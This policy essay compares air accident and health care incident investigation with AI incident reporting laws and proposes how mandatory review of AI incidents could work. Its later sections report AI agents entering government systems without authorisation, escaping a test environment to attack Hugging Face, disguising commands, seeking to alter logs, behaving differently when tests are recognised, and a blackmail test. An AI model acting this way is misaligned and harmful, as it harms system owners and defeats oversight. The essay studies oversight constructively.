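Some of the small cases mattered later. In September 2025 the NTSB issued recommendations on two old models of light aircraft, the Cessna 210 and 210B, after reviewing several landing gear investigations it had already closed. Metal fatigue could crack a hydraulic part, and there were no adequate rules for inspecting or replacing it. One landing gear failure might be due to bad luck or poor maintenance, but several with the same crack suggest a more general fault. The NTSB could find the pattern because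 it had files on the earlier cases, whereas Georgia's supreme court compared death sentences without looking at most of the life sentences.

A short standard form for each accident would be cheaper, but it would record only what someone had already noticed, and somebody had to examine the broken parts to find the cracks.

Small cases also use some of the same staff as large ones, because regional investigators often help with major crashes. The NTSB took between 17 and 22 months to report on the Alaska Airlines accident and two other airline cases from 2023, although ICAO asks countries to publish within 12 months if possible. Investigating fewer small cases might speed up the reports on large ones. However, the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes a report.

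### Getting hold of the evidence

Investigators who depend on the airline or the manufacturer for evidence need legal powers to obtain it. ICAO requires countries to give investigators unrestricted access to all available evidence without delay, which was only a recommendation until 2018. The lead investigator controls the wreckage and the flight recorders.

European law sets out these powers in more detail. Anyone involved who knows of an accident must report it, including people who designed, built or maintained the aircraft. They must also preserve documents and recordings. The investigator can question witnesses and inspect the manufacturer's records, and no one can refuse by citing confidentiality rules. The investigator has immediate access to the evidence even if a court has seized it.

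The Alaska Airlines case shows why speed matters. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the accident. Investigators also never found the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had not followed Boeing's procedure for removing parts, which was meant to document such work and ensure that they put the bolts back.

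Manufacturers also take part in investigations. Under ICAO's rules, the country responsible for an aircraft's design can appoint a representative, with advisers from the manufacturer. The representative and advisers may examine the wreckage and attend meetings, but they must hand over all the relevant information they have and may not reveal findings without permission. This gives investigators expertise they could hardly find elsewhere, but it also lets a company with a great deal to lose argue its case during the investigation. Under ICAO's rules, the independent investigator remains in control and may invite the company to comment on the draft report, but decides what the report concludes.

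The European Union lets regulators' representatives join an investigation as advisers but bars them from the meetings that determine the causes. The FAA's part in the Alaska Airlines accident shows why this exclusion is sensible.

A right to investigate is of little use without access to evidence. If a country fails to investigate an accident on its territory, ICAO allows the country where the aircraft is registered to ask to investigate instead, and to go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. But the second country gains no right to the wreckage or any other evidence the first country holds.

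### Why investigators do not assign blame

Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings over blame or liability must be separate. The main reason is that a pilot who expects a prosecutor to read his statement may say as little as possible, and then other crews will not learn from his mistake. Investigators therefore reserve witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and draft reports for safety purposes. The designated national authority can release these records only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones.

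Studies of the Board of Veterans' Appeals and of King County's restaurant inspectors offer some indirect evidence for this reasoning. The board and the inspectors both seem to have recorded fewer faults when recording them had unwelcome consequences. Neither study involved accident witnesses, though, and it would be hard to test whether pilots would talk less freely without the protection.

The separation is also incomplete. The NTSB's finding about Boeing reads very much like blame, and such a finding can damage a company's reputation whatever its legal status. American law mainly limits how the finding can be used afterwards. Lawyers suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence and have to prove fault from other evidence.

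Victims may reasonably object that an investigation that punishes nobody and keeps witness statements secret does little for them. Prosecutors and courts can still act, but they must build their own case. Investigators also cannot force anyone to change. The NTSB has no power to regulate, and in one year its staff emailed or phoned 138 times to follow up with recipients who had not answered its recommendations. European law does require a reply within 90 days, with reasons if the recipient plans to do nothing.

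### The NHS gives up its threshold

Health care in England has moved away from compulsory investigation. Under the National Health Service's (NHS) Serious Incident Framework of 2015, hospitals and other providers had to investigate every incident above a threshold of harm, such as an avoidable death, usually within 60 working days. In August 2022 NHS England, which oversees the service, published a replacement, the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, which abolished both the "Serious Incident" category and the threshold. Each organisation now draws up a plan for which incidents to investigate in depth and can deal with the others in simpler ways, such as a team discussion or a joint review of similar cases.

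Some duties remain. The law firm Bevan Brittan explains in *PSIRF the road to more consistent implementation* (2025) that NHS contracts oblige providers to follow the framework. National rules also still call for a full investigation of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and of deaths probably due to problems in care.

Research published since the change supports some of the reasons for it. *Closing investigations* (2025), based on interviews with staff in six NHS organisations, found that the old framework's emphasis on levels of harm and on closing cases often got in the way of learning. Louch, Macrae and Talbot (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, reviewed earlier research on NHS investigations. They describe a fragmented set of national and local systems for reporting and investigating incidents, and limited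 progress in reducing harm despite two decades of attention. The interviews are good evidence of how a compulsory investigation can become form-filling, but they cannot establish how many investigations were poor, or whether patients would have been safer without them.

A hospital with limited staff can reasonably argue for choosing which incidents to investigate separately. Suppose it has 50 serious incidents a year and 500 days of investigators' time. If it must investigate each one separately, it can spend ten days on each. But if 30 of them are falls with similar causes, it could study those together for 100 days and spend 20 days on each of the others.

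However, the old framework differed from air accident investigation in more than its threshold. Although NHS investigations were compulsory, most were carried out by the organisation that might have caused the harm, not by a higher body. Air accident investigators are independent of the airline and can decide how much work each case deserves, so they can keep a low threshold without treating every case the same way. The NHS experience is therefore strong evidence against requiring organisations to investigate themselves to a deadline, but much weaker evidence against requiring outsiders to investigate.

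The new framework also lets each organisation choose which cases to investigate, and it may have reason to avoid embarrassing ones. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reviewed organisations' plans and recommended that the NHS collect them in one place, develop a standard way to evaluate them and consider independent outside reviews. It also asked for a full evaluation. Until somebody compares the plans, it will be hard to tell whether patients who suffer the same harm in different hospitals get the same response.

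The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's independent investigator of health care safety, reported on the new system in October 2025, three years after the change. In *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation*, HSSIB investigator Mel Ottewill said that staff strongly supported looking for causes in the wider system and involving the people affected, and that the framework needed more resources and attention from senior leaders. In *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, HSSIB called for practical guidance on choosing a response, so that organisations would make these decisions more consistently.

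Herlihey had earlier reported, in *A new approach to patient safety incident response*, that an evaluation of the first organisations to adopt the framework found it a better way forward. But early adopters are often keener or better prepared than other organisations, and staff approval does not show that injuries fell.

*PSIRF in the independent sector*, published by IHPN, the trade body for private providers, reports on one project in which inpatient falls dropped from 36 in one year to 14 in the next after staff reviewed all of them together. The severity of harm did not decrease significantly. The drop in falls is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and a hospital is most likely to start a project on falls after an unusually bad year, when the number would probably have dropped anyway.

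The NHS has also tried the framework in general practice. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) is a formative evaluation, which is meant to improve a programme while it is running. A trial of whether the framework reduces harm would need a comparison group of similar organisations still using the old one, and few remain after the national change.

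### A cyber board that the government could dismiss

In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and private experts to investigate serious cyberattacks. The encyclopedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board* describes the NTSB as the board's model, but the board had no duties set by statute and no power to demand evidence.

President Biden's executive order of 2021 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to convene the Cyber Safety Review Board after any attack serious enough for the government to set up a special coordination group. The secretary could also convene it at other times, by choice or on the president's orders. The order told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had entered government networks through a software update. The board instead first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely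 used piece of free software. It then examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, and a 2023 intrusion into email accounts hosted by Microsoft.

The order specifically called for a review of the SolarWinds attack, but the board never produced one, so a written instruction was not enough to guarantee a review. Critics objected, and officials replied that others had already studied the attack closely. Skipping the review may have been sensible for a small board with limited time, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the government had skipped it because there was little left to learn or because the findings would be awkward.

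The board's membership also drew criticism. A senior homeland security official chaired it, and its part-time members included employees of technology companies, some of which competed with the companies under review. The board could not issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence), so it relied on voluntary cooperation.

In its Microsoft review, the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised the company's security culture, according to Lawfare. It did so even though it had industry members and no subpoena power. The board may still not have seen all the evidence it needed, since a company that cooperates voluntarily can choose what to hand over.

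The board's dependence on the government proved more damaging. It had begun a fourth review, of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered the networks of at least nine large American telecommunications companies. SecureWorld's *Disbanding DHS Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that on 20 January 2025 the new Trump administration ended all memberships of advisory committees at the Department of Homeland Security, not only this board's. This stopped the Salt Typhoon review before it was complete. SC Media's *Trump's disbanding of Cyber Safety Review Board draws ire* reports that the acting secretary said dismissed members could reapply.

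Four Democratic senators asked the department in May 2025 to restore the board, complaining that the public was losing a fuller account of the attack, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. Lawfare points out that the administration kept the executive order that created the board, so it could revive the board by appointing new members. Later announcements concerned advice and staffing. EIN Presswire's *CISA announces new advisory body to improve federal efforts in cybersecurity* reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set up the body in July 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* describes plans in November 2026 to hire several hundred more people at the agency.

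The NTSB is better protected because Congress set its duties by statute and separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974. To stop an air crash investigation, an administration would have to defy or change the law, which is harder than dismissing a committee. The statute is not a complete safeguard, since China's highest court was legally required to review every death sentence but left this to the provinces for nine years.

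### Fewer accidents, compared with what?

Air travel has become far safer since the NTSB began work in 1967, and the agency has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in that time. But over the same years airlines gained more reliable engines, flight simulators, better weather forecasts and automatic collision warnings. Accident investigations contributed to some of these improvements, while others would have come anyway. Almost every country has joined the treaty behind ICAO's rules, so there is no good group of countries without crash investigations to compare against.

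Comparing aircraft just above and just below 2,250 kg could understate the benefit of compulsory investigation, which covers serious incidents only for the heavier ones. If investigators find a fault in an engine that both types use, the recommendation should make both safer, so the comparison would find less difference the better the investigations work.

Researchers could run a narrower test using the EU's exemption for light aircraft. Presumably, some authorities still investigate accidents in which nobody was seriously hurt, while others skip most of them. Researchers could count how many of the accidents behind multi-accident recommendations were exempt. If many were, authorities that skip exempt accidents would probably miss dangerous patterns.

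The NTSB could also test how well it investigates small cases by choosing 50 single-investigator cases a year at random and giving each a second investigation by a full team that had not seen the first report. If the teams found that only one or two of the first reports had omitted an important safety problem, the short investigations would probably be good enough. If ten had, then at last year's volume more than 200 reports a year would have such an omission.

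## Who decides today whether a serious AI incident is reported and reviewed

An AI developer may be the only party that knows one of its systems has done something dangerous. Before an outside body can examine the event, someone at the company has to notice it, decide it is serious and report it. A plane crash, by contrast, is hard to hide, so investigators usually learn of it even if the airline keeps quiet.

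*Classification* is deciding whether an event meets the definition of a serious incident, *reporting* is telling a public authority or the people affected, and *review* is an examination of what happened by a body independent of the company. Current AI laws mostly make reporting compulsory but leave classification to the company and review to a regulator's discretion. In Australia, where a serious case arose in 2026, even reporting was optional.

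### OpenAI's models in Australian government systems

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's later statement. The model had trouble finding the figure and entered non-public parts of a statistics service at Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The company also said its models had retrieved statistics and technical information, but no individual records, from three other public bodies.

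The dates come from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts the access in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. In July other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI began searching its old records for similar events. Its security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

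Staff there saw the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the service offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public four days later and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026).

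| What was happening | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet documented the access | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency had the email but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

Legal deadlines for reporting usually start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit by nearly four weeks. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days; only better monitoring could have done that. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently.

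On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, but had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

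Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency could not ask for a review until the email arrived.

OpenAI's description of the event changed, too. OpenAI reported in its September email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials (passwords or other keys to a system). Its later statement, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The change may simply reflect a continuing investigation. But on 18 September, between the two accounts, officials assured their minister that there was no evidence of access to credentials. That assurance matched OpenAI's first account, and the agency's own staff were still checking the logs to see whether that account was complete.

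The agency rated the incident's impact as low and advised the minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. Its head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Telling the affected organisation is therefore a weak substitute for telling a regulator, because a victim may also prefer to keep quiet.

The federal police did not start an investigation on their own initiative either. They told the inquiry that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports.

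### Plans in Australia and Britain

The government ordered a rapid review led by the Prime Minister's department, and the review produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November ministers accepted all of them and announced that they would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a plan without a draft bill, a start date or a definition of the incidents it would cover. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their AI agents, and acknowledged that whether to report was still their decision.

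The plan would apply to "frontier" companies, those with the most advanced models. They would have to quickly report incidents to the government, maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, keep up with new rules and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator could impose penalties. Evaluation is different from incident review, however, because an evaluator who tests a model in March can't establish what another version of it did in June without the June logs.

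One of the review's 18 recommendations was that the government consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents involving AI agents and of "misaligned behaviour", in which an AI system takes actions that its users did not intend. This could change how incidents are classified more than any deadline would. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so a definition based on harm might have excluded it. A definition based on the model's conduct would include it, much as air accident investigators examine near misses as well as crashes.

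The government has not published the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the review showed that Australia already had very good cyber defences. He may be right, but outsiders can't check his summary. The reviewers were also government agencies, assessing a case in which another agency had taken four days to alert the country's cyber intelligence service.

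An Australian parliamentary committee wanted to go further than the government. In a letter of 12 October, it proposed giving outside experts access to the companies' systems and a duty to report the risks and incidents they find, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which summarises an ABC News story. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report makes 46 recommendations and envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the laboratories. Someone other than the company could then decide that an event was serious, whereas under an ordinary reporting law the regulator never hears about an event that the company wrongly dismisses as minor.

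The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalizing companies based on information the companies are required to disclose, though regulators could still impose penalties if they investigated independently. Air accident investigators protect witness statements for much the same reason, but prosecutors can question the witnesses again after a crash. Independent investigators of an AI incident may have little evidence unless the law also gives them a right to the developer's records.

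In Britain even reporting is voluntary. On 18 November the House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls for mandatory incident reporting. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses, including the lack of any duty to report incidents or near misses and the lack of legal powers to access models. The country's AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation. The committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It also heard from former employees that contracts and financial pressure can discourage staff from speaking up, which makes incidents less likely to become known. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training.

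Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since proposed an international agreement under which developers would report incidents and independent experts would assess how well those developers manage risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He hopes other governments will sign it in November 2027.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on reporting. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses.

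Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for an infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement of the law. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which addresses OpenAI's reason for waiting in the Australian case.

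The provider then investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must cooperate with the authority and tell it before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of the notification. These can include removing a dangerous product from the market, but the article does not oblige officials to establish for themselves what happened. Because the first report may be incomplete, the seven days could run out before the provider finishes investigating. Authorities must also report each incident to the European Commission, whether or not they have acted on it, so the law allows for cases in which they do nothing.

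Article 73 was due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since the article concerns only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until those duties apply. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting, and released a draft for consultation that September.

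A separate duty already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Under Article 55 of the Act, their developers must track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other harm. It allows five days for a serious security breach affecting the model, such as the theft of its *weights* (the numbers that determine how it works). The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, but it chooses when to do so.

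### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. On the published facts, the Medicare breach fits none of these descriptions. A model acted without its developer's authorisation inside a foreign government's systems, but nobody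 was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 goes further than the European rules in one respect, because the Office of Emergency Services *must* review the reports that developers send. It may also review reports that members of the public send through the same channel, so it can sometimes learn of an incident that the developer didn't report. But the duty is to review reports, not to investigate the incidents themselves. The office can notice that an account is vague or inconsistent, but it would struggle to notice that the developer had left something out, just as an appeal court that reads only the trial record cannot find evidence the police withheld.

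New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It also creates a state office to oversee developers. Because the deadline depends on the developer's own determination, a slow or reluctant company can delay its report by continuing to study an event without reaching a conclusion.

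### A banned account in Canada

Companies also decide what to do about dangerous users, and these decisions too may never become public. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over violent content. OpenAI says it considered alerting the Canadian police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan to harm anyone. In February 2026 the account's owner carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It then told the Canadian government that it had widened its criteria for referral and would have reported the account under the new criteria.

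Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The wider criteria will also refer more people to the police who would never have hurt anyone, which is the opposite error and a serious one for those people. A single attack is a poor basis for choosing between the two thresholds. Useful evidence would come from the other accounts that OpenAI banned and considered referring but did not. OpenAI holds those records, and the public learned about this account because of what its owner did later.

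The Australian case was also unusual among AI incident reports because OpenAI volunteered it. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The search for these incidents covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. No regulator could easily repeat that work, so the number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard each company looks. Outsiders do find some incidents. Common Dreams reports that Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, identified undisclosed attempted breaches by OpenAI's models in May.

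### Who has to investigate

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Who classifies the event | Report to an authority | Outside review of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Developer | Compulsory, within 2 to 15 days | Authority must take measures, but the developer investigates |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Developer | Compulsory, without undue delay | At the Commission's discretion |
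| California | In force | Developer, though the public can also report | Compulsory, usually within 15 days | State must review the report, not the event |
| New York | Starts in January 2027 | Developer | Compulsory, within 72 hours | No automatic investigation |
| Australia | Government plan | Undecided | Compulsory, "rapidly" | Independent evaluation of models, with nothing specific on incidents |
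| Britain | No law | Developer | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Outside review sometimes happens without a law requiring it. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack on Hugging Face, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). None of the laws in the table required that analysis. But a long outside report on one incident does not guarantee that the people affected by another will learn about it promptly. OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare incident by 26 August, and Services Australia did not hear of it for another 15 days.

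No regime in the table yet requires an outside body to investigate every serious AI incident, as national investigators must after an air crash. California comes closest by requiring an office to read what the developer sends. In every regime, the process starts when the developer judges that something serious has happened, unless a member of the public, an employee or a victim finds out and speaks up first.

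## How mandatory review of serious AI incidents could work

When an Indian High Court reviews a death sentence, it has a prisoner, a verdict and a trial record, all of which may be missing after a serious AI incident. The people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved, the developer holds most of the evidence, and running the model again may not reproduce what happened. A law requiring outside investigation would have to deal with these problems, and with a number of reports that can grow much faster than a public body can hire staff.

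### Harm that victims cannot trace

When a bank refuses someone a loan, she usually doesn't learn why. If an AI system confused her with somebody else, she can't complain about the mistake because she doesn't know it happened. The developer may not know either, since it happened at the bank, which regulators call the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system).

Even a victim who notices the harm may be unable to trace it. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about the July 2026 attack on its systems when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts OpenAI's delay at a week or more. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.

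A reviewing body therefore needs sources besides victims and developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones from individuals, journalists and watchdog groups. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports for giving users, academics and whistleblowers no way to submit them.

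The body would also need powers over deployers, because they know whom a system affected. India's telecoms regulator has drafted rules of this kind. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's summary, phone companies would keep an inventory of their AI systems, secure audit rights in contracts with suppliers, and report serious incidents. An investigator who found a fault in one model could use these inventories to learn which companies had installed it, then have them look for customers it had harmed.

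### Evidence in the developer's hands

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is the best available guide to what investigators need. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what OpenAI let the investigators see. A month earlier, METR, which employs Wijk and Cotra, had published a list of what such an inquiry should have, and The Decoder summarised the list.

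| What METR wanted in July | What the August inquiry got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them missing a small part |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, over three visits |

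OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Any reviewing body could use the same check, which compares one set of records with another without relying on the company's word.

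The investigators' lack of access to the model was a bigger problem. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting down a dangerous model is sensible, but it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised a command it ran. The disguises the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Courts do not normally face the risk that a defendant has altered the trial record, but other agents had wanted to alter or delete their logs. The investigators saw none succeed, though they could not rule it out.

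A duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to begin when staff first suspect an incident, before anyone has decided whether it is serious. It should cover the logs, the exact version of the model, and the instructions and tools it had at the time. The company could keep this frozen version encrypted if investigators could run it under guard on the premises. The logs also need to be stored where the agents cannot reach them. METR (2026) argued in October that companies should treat their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

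American companies have no general duty of this kind. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding when an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions during training or testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency legal authority to obtain the information it needs to find an incident's cause.

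### What evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI gave the August inquiry seven questions to answer about 18 days of activity. It could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the visit, and it allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgment during drafting and editing. A critic on the forum LessWrong praised their work but would not call it independent, and suggested compulsory investigation of incidents above a set severity.

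Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, is considerably better. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

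Some other evaluators, such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews for Anthropic and need its approval to publish. Others can publish without permission but do not have the access an employee has.

Researchers who work inside a company might hear about an incident that nobody reported. They can also check whether the company would notice one. METR reported in October that two outside researchers had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

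Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and no law obliges it to continue. The METR team is also smaller. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. The team seems better suited to investigating particular incidents, since three people learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days.

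### Why running the model again may not settle it

A language model's output is partly random, so it can respond differently to the same request. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 100. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the behavior, and needs about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. If the model behaves better when the task looks like a test, and the rate falls to one in 1,000, the investigator has about a three in four chance of never seeing the behavior in 300 runs.

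Small changes in a test's set-up can also affect its results. In 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional user. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* reports that staff at another AI company ran a similar test before Anthropic had released its method, and got notably different results. In early versions, Claude's reasoning mentioned that the scenario was a test. These mentions stopped only after the staff changed the names, added irrelevant emails and made the clues subtler. Their test also used only text, while Anthropic's model could operate a computer and had instructions that ruled out the alternatives to blackmail.

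Investigators with the original logs and the frozen model could restart the model from just before it went wrong, using the same inputs instead of guessing at the set-up. They could then change one thing at a time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) can help them choose what to change. It divides possible causes into the system's training and design, the circumstances and inputs, and the agent's own errors of observation or decision, and it lists the information needed to test each. The Hugging Face attack would still be hard to rerun because hundreds of agents were influencing one another.

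Reviewers can also easily blame the model too quickly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a harmful action doesn't prove a harmful motive, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. A review body that considered only the action might order a company to retrain a model when the test was at fault.

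### One fault, several companies

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during testing and found four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the test environment had accidentally misled the models, one of which attacked a real company's website. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases, and The Next Web had earlier linked breaches at three laboratories to one vendor. An investigator who could see only one laboratory's files might have looked no further than that laboratory's model.

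Firms that only rented out computers can also hold useful evidence. Public Citizen, a campaign group, notes that the OpenAI agents also exploited a weakness in a customer's environment hosted by another company, Modal Labs. So the power to demand records has to cover hosts and vendors as well as developers and deployers.

Sometimes no single system is at fault. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to one another and prices rose without an agreement between sellers. They object that the draft European guidance assumes one system and one event. They also cite an attack in which hackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. Someone handling only one of those tasks would have had little to report.

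The body therefore needs to compare reports as well as investigate them one by one. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national database for this purpose. One of its directors argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that companies could look for the root cause if they saw several incidents together.

### When reports multiply

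Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a privacy commission within three to five days. According to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month until June 2026, then 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September. In the first 16 days of October it received 830, about nine times the daily rate in spring.

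These were data leaks, not AI incidents as such, though *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, links many of them to attackers' use of AI tools. Of the 830 leaks, 22 affected at least a million people and four affected more than 10 million. At that pace, requiring an investigation of every leak that affected at least a million people would lead to about 500 investigations a year. A threshold of 10 million would lead to about 90.

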